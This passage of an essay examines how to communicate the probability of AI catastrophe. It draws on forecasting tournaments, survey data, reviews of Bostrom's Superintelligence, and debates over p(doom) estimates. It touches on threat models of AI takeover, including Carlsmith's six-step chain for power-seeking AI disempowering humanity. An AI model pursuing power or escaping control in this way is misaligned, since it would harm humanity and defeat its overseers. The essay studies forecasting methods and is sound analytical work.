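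The official phrases did much better than the two-category scale. Each has a published numerical meaning (an "even chance" is 45% to 55%), and using them reduced ordinary forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%. The tournament is therefore strong evidence against having only two or three categories, but weak evidence against a good set of seven phrases, at least for ordinary forecasters.

Most forecasters didn't try to be very precise. About half of the forecasts were multiples of ten percentage points, and another quarter were multiples of five. The average superforecaster could use about eleven probability categories before finer distinctions stopped measurably improving her scores. The researchers' regression implies that a man of average age and skill who wasn't a superforecaster could use fewer than four, though this figure is low partly because small gains are hard to detect for someone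 who made few forecasts.

Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which was interested in forecasts of political violence, that concerns about false precision "can be real". She objected to coarse scales mainly because they throw away the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful people.

For AI catastrophe, nobody can find out how many categories of probability are worth using. The tournament's results come from comparing many forecasts with what happened, and the average forecast was made about 76 days before its question was resolved. The gains from precision were similar for longer and shorter forecasts, but no question took many years to settle. Forecasters also saw their questions resolve, so they could learn from their mistakes. If Bostrom had written 30%, no one could have shown that it was better than 25%, or that "plausible" was as good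 as either.

### What does "a fair chance" mean?

The rounding test favors words by assuming that everyone knows which range of probabilities a phrase stands for, but readers of ordinary prose are not given these ranges.

Friedman and colleagues give an example from 1961, when President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a plan for exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put its probability of success at about 30%, but wrote to Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The brigadier general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. The invasion failed, and years later the general still regretted not insisting on figures.

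Kennedy's mistake was not unusual. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) report in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* that a large body of research finds people differ considerably in how they interpret words such as "likely" and "unlikely". This variation also explains why the tournament researchers rounded numbers instead of asking some forecasters to use words. If a forecaster says she has "high confidence", nobody can tell whether to score that as 70% or 90%.

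Unlike the rounding result, this problem easily extends to forecasts that nobody can score. Two people can read the same sentence about AI, one taking it to mean a 10% chance and the other 70%, and never discover that they understood it differently.

Some words don't express a likelihood at all. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser reproduce a set of American intelligence guidelines that lists "possible", "might" and "could" as undetermined, and ranks other words from very unlikely to very likely. The "could" in Salamon and Muehlhauser's 2012 introduction would count as undetermined.

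### Do ranges cost an author trust?

Readers might take the doubt expressed by a range such as "5% to 60%" as a sign that the author doesn't know what she is talking about.

Van der Bles and her colleagues tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 participants. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperatures. One group saw only a best estimate, a second saw the estimate with a numerical range, and a third saw the estimate with a sentence about uncertainty. In the unemployment text, the estimate was 1,484,000 people and the range was 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while the third group read that the true figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

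The participants then rated how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and the report's writers. The table gives their average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more uncertainty or more trust.

| What people saw | Uncertainty of the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
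| Estimate and sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People who saw the range noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number fell so little that the drop could easily have been chance, and their trust in the writers didn't fall. The sentence reduced trust in the number by about a point, a fairly large effect (0.75 standard deviations), and trust in the writers by less (0.28 standard deviations). In a second experiment, the sentence again reduced trust in the number but made no significant difference to trust in the writers.

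AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, a summary by a group that collects research relevant to the future of AI, concludes that giving the public numerical uncertainty is "fine". That seems right for official statistics. But the comparison between the range and the sentence was a little unfair. People who saw the range could tell that the estimate might be out by about 5%, whereas those who read "somewhat higher or lower" could imagine an error of any size. They may have distrusted the sentence because it was less informative, which is still a reason to prefer a range.

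A wide range may not make readers properly cautious. In the second experiment, the researchers halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others, which made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers seem to notice that there is a range without paying much attention to its width. However, even the doubled range was only about 10% either side of the estimate. People would probably notice that 5% to 60% is wide, since its top is twelve times its bottom.

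There are other reasons to be careful about applying this to AI. The experiments used measured facts from an official report, and readers may respond differently to a philosopher's estimate of something that has never happened. Van der Bles and colleagues also mention earlier work by Johnson and Slovic, in which a range made an agency seem honest and competent to some people but dishonest and incompetent to others.

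They cite another study in which people's existing opinions about climate change or gun laws affected how they interpreted a numerical range. Readers could easily do the same with AI. Given a range of 5% to 60%, someone who already thinks the danger is science fiction may remember "5%", and someone who is already frightened may remember "60%". A single figure or a well-defined phrase gives readers less room to do this than a range does, and an undefined word gives them the most.

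### How reviewers read the book

The reviews of *Superintelligence* show how some careful readers interpreted Bostrom's words. The reviewers were a handful of people who chose to write about the book, so we can't infer from their reviews what the average reader thought.

Brundage, whose summary turned "plausible" into "likely", was milder in his abstract. There he wrote that superintelligent machines would create catastrophic risks if people didn't manage them properly, and a risk can be catastrophic even if its probability is quite low. He found the book "highly tentative and caveated" in important respects, and thought this appropriate when research on the subject had barely begun.

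In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects to the vagueness of Bostrom's claim that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would pursue certain goals, such as acquiring resources, in a "wide range" of situations. Goertzel asks whether that means 10%, 90%, 1% or 0.01%. He finds it hard to argue with a statement that could mean any of these, and suspects that Bostrom wrote it that way to avoid being definitively wrong.

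He has a similar complaint about the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with almost any goal. In principle, he writes, the laws of thermodynamics allow your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao. Nobody worries about this because it is extremely unlikely. He thinks Bostrom should have said more about which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely in practice.

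Goertzel then supplies the probability that Bostrom left out. He admits that Bostrom never says outright that ordinary AI research would probably kill everyone, but he finds it "very clear what he actually thinks". In Goertzel's summary, Bostrom believes superintelligence is very likely to lead to terrible outcomes, such as human extinction, unless people meet extremely particular conditions.

Goertzel's evidence is mostly the book's tone and emphasis. One chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and he thinks its real answer is "maybe – we can't rule it out". He points out that Bostrom could have asked whether doom was a plausible outcome, or written a matching chapter about utopia. He thinks Bostrom presents arguments that a disaster is possible as if they showed it was likely.

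Goertzel may have been right about Bostrom's private opinion, but "very likely" is Goertzel's own phrase. The book gives no figure or range, so he inferred Bostrom's view from what the text seemed to imply.

In 2024, Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* listed "The default outcome is (very likely) doom" as the sixth of Bostrom's claims. It objects that a lot has to go "consistently and infallibly wrong" for the theory to work out. Catastrophe can be plausible without everything having to go wrong infallibly, so part of the article's case is against a stronger claim than "a plausible default outcome". The author could also have heard far more confident predictions of doom by then and attributed that confidence to the book.

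So these writers mostly made Bostrom's wording more alarming. The exception is Goertzel's "we can't rule it out", which is weaker than "plausible", but he was describing what the chapter had proved, not what Bostrom believed. A printed range of 5% to 60% would have made "very likely" hard to justify as a summary. It wouldn't have satisfied Goertzel, who says that neither Bostrom nor anyone else knows enough to estimate even roughly how common those shared goals would be. He would probably have made the same objection to a rough number for catastrophe. He would then have been criticizing Bostrom's figure instead of his hints, but they could at least have agreed on what Bostrom had claimed.

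### Etzioni's attack on the surveys

Bostrom did print other people's numbers, and in September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, attacked them in *MIT Technology Review*. He complained that Bostrom's main source of data on when human-level AI would arrive was surveys of researchers' opinions, and he offered a survey of his own.

AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) describes how it worked. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question to 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers in the field. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty of them replied:

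| When they expected it | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years away | 6 | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years away | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon. His article's subtitle claimed that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. They wrote that his results agreed with those in *Superintelligence*, where more than half of the experts also put even a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. Russell, who was worried about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

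Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument. A person can think that a danger is several decades away and still think it is serious, as many people do about climate change. The survey could also have supported a very different headline, such as the one Dafoe and Russell suggested, because 75% of respondents expected superintelligence to arrive eventually.

Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most cited AI researchers who replied to Bostrom's survey put at least a 15% chance on a bad outcome. That figure combined two answers, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad", and only the second meant existential catastrophe. The average probability those researchers gave to catastrophe alone was 7.6%. Dafoe and Russell named both categories, so they didn't misreport anything, but a reader who remembered only the 15% could easily think it was the risk of extinction.

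Etzioni published a short response in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He didn't withdraw his survey, and said he was pleased that everyone agreed on the need to judge the risk of AI from data. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe was a research associate, called the response constructive.

Someone who thinks Bostrom was wise to leave out his own number could point to this dispute. Dafoe and Russell complained that Etzioni had distracted readers from the book's main argument, which didn't depend on any particular date. People argued about the survey even though Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near.

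But Etzioni was attacking borrowed figures about dates, so we can't infer from his attack how critics would have treated Bostrom's own figure for catastrophe. They might have attacked it more fiercely because it was his own, but they might also have found it harder to misrepresent him. One of the most useful sentences in Dafoe and Russell's defence is Bostrom's remark that the experts in his survey gave too little probability to late dates. He expressed that opinion in words, but it was definite enough to show that he wasn't predicting an imminent breakthrough. The book has no equally definite sentence about how likely he thought catastrophe was.

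### A range compared with a single figure or silence

We can roughly estimate how far numbers and words might each mislead readers. Suppose Bostrom had privately put the risk at 30%, an invented figure. Let a reader's error be the square of the difference between 30% and the probability she takes away from the book. Bostrom would expect her Brier score to be worse than his by this amount, if anyone could ever score them.

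A reader who takes the book to mean "very likely", and understands that as 85%, is 55 points too high. Her penalty is 0.55², or about 0.30. If Bostrom had printed "5% to 60%", a reader who remembered only the top of the range would be 30 points too high, with a penalty of 0.09, and one who remembered only the bottom would be 25 points too low, with a penalty of about 0.06. Even the worst misreading of the range has less than a third of the penalty for this misreading of the words.

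The comparison depends on the range being narrow enough to be informative. If the narrowest range Bostrom could honestly give was "1% to 99%", readers would learn no more from it than from "plausible". The comparison also depends on misreadings being equally bad in both directions. Someone who thinks underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it might prefer the alarming words.

A single figure of 30% from Bostrom would reduce the penalty to zero for everyone who believed it. But a Brier score measures only the probability a person gives, not how firmly she holds it. A reader might treat 30% as settled and feel cheated if Bostrom changed it to 10% a year later. She might also adjust it too little when she learned something new, which was Hanson's worry about anchoring.

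The experiments with officials measured support for a plan and interest in more information, so they don't show how far a reader's own estimate would move towards an author's figure. A reader who had never thought about the subject would be sensible to move some way towards a figure from Bostrom, because he had studied it for years. Anchoring is a mistake only if she gives the figure more weight than his reasons justify, and she would have less excuse for that if he gave a range with his reasons next to it.

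If an author gives a range, journalists may print only one end of it or the midpoint. The author can't prevent this, but can make it less tempting by stating the range in the same sentence as the claim instead of in an endnote. Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to ordinary descriptions of uncertainty, so an author doesn't have to choose between words and numbers. Bostrom could have kept the word "plausible" and put "very roughly 5% to 60%" in brackets after it.

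Bostrom would also have had to say which risk the range described, since "5% to 60%" alone could mean the risk of catastrophe this century or the risk if superintelligence arrives and nobody does any more safety work.

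## How good have informal numbers been?

Other people have published the kind of number Bostrom left out, and journalists now routinely repeat these figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several that were circulating that September. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has given a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may not mean extinction.

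Figures like these are hard to judge without the reasoning behind them. Three older estimates make better test cases because their authors explained at least a little of their reasoning.

### Where the numbers came from

In 2011, the blogger Alexander Kruel began sending researchers a set of questions about AI. One asked how likely "badly done AI" was to have negative consequences, such as human extinction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

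Legg showed no calculation, and the top of his range is ten times the bottom. Still, the range tells readers more than "plausible" does, since it rules out both one in a thousand and near certainty. He was more exact about dates. TIME reports that in the same interview he gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Bostrom was also more definite about timing than about catastrophe, but he gave no range for the chance of catastrophe.

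Another of Kruel's respondents pointed out that the question was flawed, because an AI with no bad consequences might not count as badly done. The respondent still multiplied rough guesses for the steps of one scenario and got 0.0045%, in an answer Kruel posted on LessWrong as Xixidu. That is less than a thousandth of Legg's lowest figure, though the respondent warned that the scenario was narrow. Kruel interviewed 37 experts in all, and most seem to have found extinction implausible, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*.

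In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, who worked at Bostrom's institute, puts the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 10%. He starts from surveys in which AI researchers gave about a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century. He thinks we shouldn't be shocked if such machines took over our future. To get from 50% to 10%, he must have put the risk at about 20% if such machines arrive, but he doesn't derive the 20% from anything. His 10% also allows for people responding to the danger, so it doesn't measure Bostrom's "default outcome".

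Ord asks readers not to treat his figures as objective or precise. He wants to convey the right order of magnitude, and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. Even figures this rough let readers compare risks in a way they couldn't if he had called them all "serious". He put the risk from nuclear war at one in a thousand, a hundred times lower than his figure for AI, and errors of that size are too small to account for the difference.

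In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke his estimate into six steps. The probabilities below cover the period to 2070, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a cost they can afford | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
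| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In 2022 he revised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

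A reader who disagrees with Carlsmith can say which row is wrong. But small changes to several rows can change the final figure a lot. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the product would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be just under 2%. Few people could confidently say that the third row should be 40% and not 50%. Long chains may also push the answer down. A person who doesn't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened may give each later one a middling probability, and six middling probabilities multiply to a small number.

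According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, reviewers who filled in the same model got different results. The model's steps showed where they disagreed but did not resolve the disagreement. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, arrived at 0.4% but still thought major efforts to understand and reduce the risk were justified.

Bostrom could have attempted a similar estimate in 2014. His book discusses whether superintelligence will arrive, whether one system could take over and whether people could control it. These questions cover most of what Carlsmith needed for his estimate.

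### Would they give the same number again?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah told AI Impacts that he was about 90% confident AI would turn out fine without extra intervention by people worried about the long term. He added that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%. Those answers imply a 20% or 5% chance that things go wrong, so his estimate of the risk could vary fourfold without his learning anything new.

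Wording can matter about as much. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. The median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control future advanced AI systems, and their median answer was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely.

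The medians make the answers look more inconsistent than they were. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% straight to 10%. The averages were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%. Each version of the question also went to different people, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves.

Estimates of dates were no steadier. The researchers in that survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are largely made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. In a survey a year earlier, the date for tasks had been 2060. If instability were a good reason to leave out a number, Bostrom should also have left out the dates in his own survey.

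### Experts and superforecasters

The most thorough attempt to produce better numbers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. From June to October 2022, it brought together 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts, mostly on particular risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for persuading others.

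The organisers could not yet check forecasts of extinction by 2100, so they also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who were best at this gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgment, or only a better idea of what the rest of the group thought.

The median AI expert's final estimate was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster's was 0.38%, about an eighth of that. The two groups were proportionally much closer on the chance of a disaster, from any cause, that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The experts put it at 20% and the superforecasters at 9%. Neither question covers every kind of existential catastrophe.

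The forecasts behind these medians also vary enormously. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* had to exclude forecasts of exactly zero from some of its averages. Even among the remaining forecasts, a very optimistic one for AI extinction was about one in 80 million per year.

Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about existential risk. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

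Months of argument changed few minds. Karger, the institute's research director, says in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that AI experts began at 6% and superforecasters at 0.5%. By the end, the gap in percentage points had roughly halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', and Karger thinks news from outside the tournament may explain some of the change. He describes an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book. A superforecaster replied that this was one random philosopher's beliefs, and the two made no further progress.

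A danger with informal numbers is that people can later use them as evidence, as someone did with Ord's figure less than three years after he offered it as a rough personal judgment. The tournament's background material also listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, so some of the experts' final forecasts may have been based partly on other people's guesses.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a smaller study of 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Karger says the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but hardly changed their forecasts. The researchers looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might bring the two groups' forecasts closer. They expected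 the best of these to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

The groups disagreed less than their headline numbers for 2100 suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by then. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including AI killing half of humanity, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. So the sceptics weren't confident that AI would be safe, and much of the dispute was about when it would become dangerous.

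### Two percent or one in thirty million

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. Karger's first thought was that he could have just asked random people on the internet instead.

The researchers then showed members of the public a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities, and asked them to answer in the form "one in so many" instead of as a percentage. The median estimate for AI extinction fell to one in 30 million. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths, while a risk of one in 30 million means about 270.

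The researchers changed two things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the list and how much from the new format. The lower figure is also not obviously better. When the researchers cut the least likely events from the list, several people chose whichever probability was now the lowest. They may have picked the smallest number available to mean "very unlikely", just as people answering in percentages may pick 1% or 2%.

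People in important jobs also describe similar probabilities in different ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at maybe 15%. News reports treat Hinton's estimate of 10–20% as a warning.

It isn't clear how far this result applies to someone like Bostrom. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking personally in the comments on the announcement, expected a smaller effect on them, since most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but another commenter replied that a drop much smaller than the public's could still be enormous. If the experts' 3% estimate fell by a factor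 of a thousand, it would become about one in 33,000.

Before publishing an estimate, an author should at least try the question both as a percentage and as a frequency. Someone who writes "20%" can ask whether "one in five" still seems right, and compare it with a risk she knows, such as one round of Russian roulette (about 17%). The format is less likely to mislead her at this level than it is with tiny probabilities.

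### Can anyone check them?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants did on the AI questions. The table shows the probability they had given to what happened on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

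| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts may have done better only because they expected fast change everywhere, so their result may not be a reason to trust them more about extinction. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential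 Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks, so it didn't show whose views on extinction to believe, which the institute had hoped it would. With only 38 questions, a weak relationship could have gone undetected, and people who disagreed about extinction had often made similar short-term forecasts.

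The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, which gives some support to combining forecasts. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule would also do well on human extinction, because it would be right every year until extinction happened.

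For the same reason, outcomes can't fairly settle which extinction forecast was best. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.1%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores will be 0.01 and 0.000001, and the second forecast will win because lower scores are better. Nobody could compare the scores if AI had killed everyone, so anyone who did compare them would find that the more optimistic forecast had won, even if humanity had been very lucky to survive.

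Forecasts of dates don't have this problem, so the survey in *Superintelligence* is easier to assess. Bostrom's respondents gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. It didn't arrive, so that forecast scores 0.01, whereas a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One result is little evidence of the respondents' skill, but it counts slightly in their favour. They also gave human-level machine intelligence even odds of arriving by 2040. That forecast will be easier to judge in a few years, as will Bostrom's opinion that they gave too little probability to late dates. Progress since 2022 has been faster than most forecasters expected, which doesn't support his opinion, though the respondents' 90% date of 2075 is still a long way off.

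One question in the tournament, which settles in 2030, is whether Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

If Bostrom had printed a probability of catastrophe, nobody could ever have scored it fairly in this way. But readers could have compared a number, unlike the word "plausible", with what he said later, as they can compare Carlsmith's 5% with his 10%, and asked which of Bostrom's reasons had changed.

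### The case against using them in policy

In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should ignore such estimates. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, now called AI as Normal Technology. They say that a government has to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them, and that nobody can justify these numbers. They don't object to private forecasts or, in principle, to giving probabilities for unique events.

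Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, they argue that nobody can calculate the risk, because there are no similar past cases and no well-tested theory. Past animal extinctions, for example, can't be used to estimate how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent machine. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, which varied widely in the tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

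Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record wouldn't make up for missing reasons. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One reports it honestly. The other does too, except that she reports anything below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their answers differ on only about one question in a hundred, and those differences barely affect their scores. Showing reliably that the honest forecaster is better would take on the order of a trillion questions using Brier scores, or about a hundred million using the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

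That objection is strong against treating 1% as different from one in a million, but much weaker against larger estimates. If a forecaster gives 20% to events that happen 1% of the time, she will expect about twenty in a hundred to happen and see about one. Against Hinton's or Ord's figure, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their other point, that skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to questions about AI catastrophe. The tournament results published since then support that point, because short-run accuracy didn't predict views on extinction.

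The same results show that the tournament's domain experts forecast AI progress more accurately than its superforecasters. This counts against another part of the essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if people trusted any of the tournament's estimates, it should be the superforecasters', since earlier research had found domain experts less accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons for bias in the other direction but leave them aside, because people were using high estimates to argue for restrictions. This is a fair way to assign the burden of proof in a debate about restrictions, but it can't show that the risk is low.

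Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They had recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he suggested that policies should also help if it is high. He had found a real gap in their argument, since anyone who says that restrictions increase the risk needs some view of how large it would be with and without them.

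Another reader thought the problem was worse than Narayanan and Kapoor had said. People can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody acts, but AI poses no danger unless people build it. Forecasters could instead assume that companies will make AI more capable without making it safer, but companies work on both together because they want their products to do what users ask. This reader concluded that the probabilities were useless for policy. That goes too far, since a forecaster can estimate the risk under a particular policy, but the argument is a good reason to distrust any figure for what will happen "by default".

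The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused writers who oppose basing policy on such estimates of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how people should revise their credences. The criticism doesn't address their objection, because a person can think that everyone should have a credence in AI extinction and still doubt that a government should restrict an industry on the basis of somebody else's credence.

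Karger's better reply, which resembles Bostrom's endnote, is that politicians who discuss the risk already assume it is large enough to matter but rarely say how large. With published figures, people can at least say that they are much more or much less worried than the experts, and explain what they think the experts missed. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger also concedes that policymakers find it harder to rely on an unexplained number from strangers than on analysts who can describe how something would happen. A commenter on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests first asking how high the risk would have to be before people accepted a particular sacrifice to reduce it. Forecasters would then only have to say whether they think the risk is above or below that level.

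Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to keep publishing but to explain their methods and evidence, and they praise the tournament for doing so. They say policymakers should ignore the aggregate results of surveys that only collect researchers' opinions. By that standard, the averages of 17.2% and 7.6% in the endnote to *Superintelligence* were the wrong numbers to print. Bostrom's own estimate, with his reasons, would have come closer to what they ask for.
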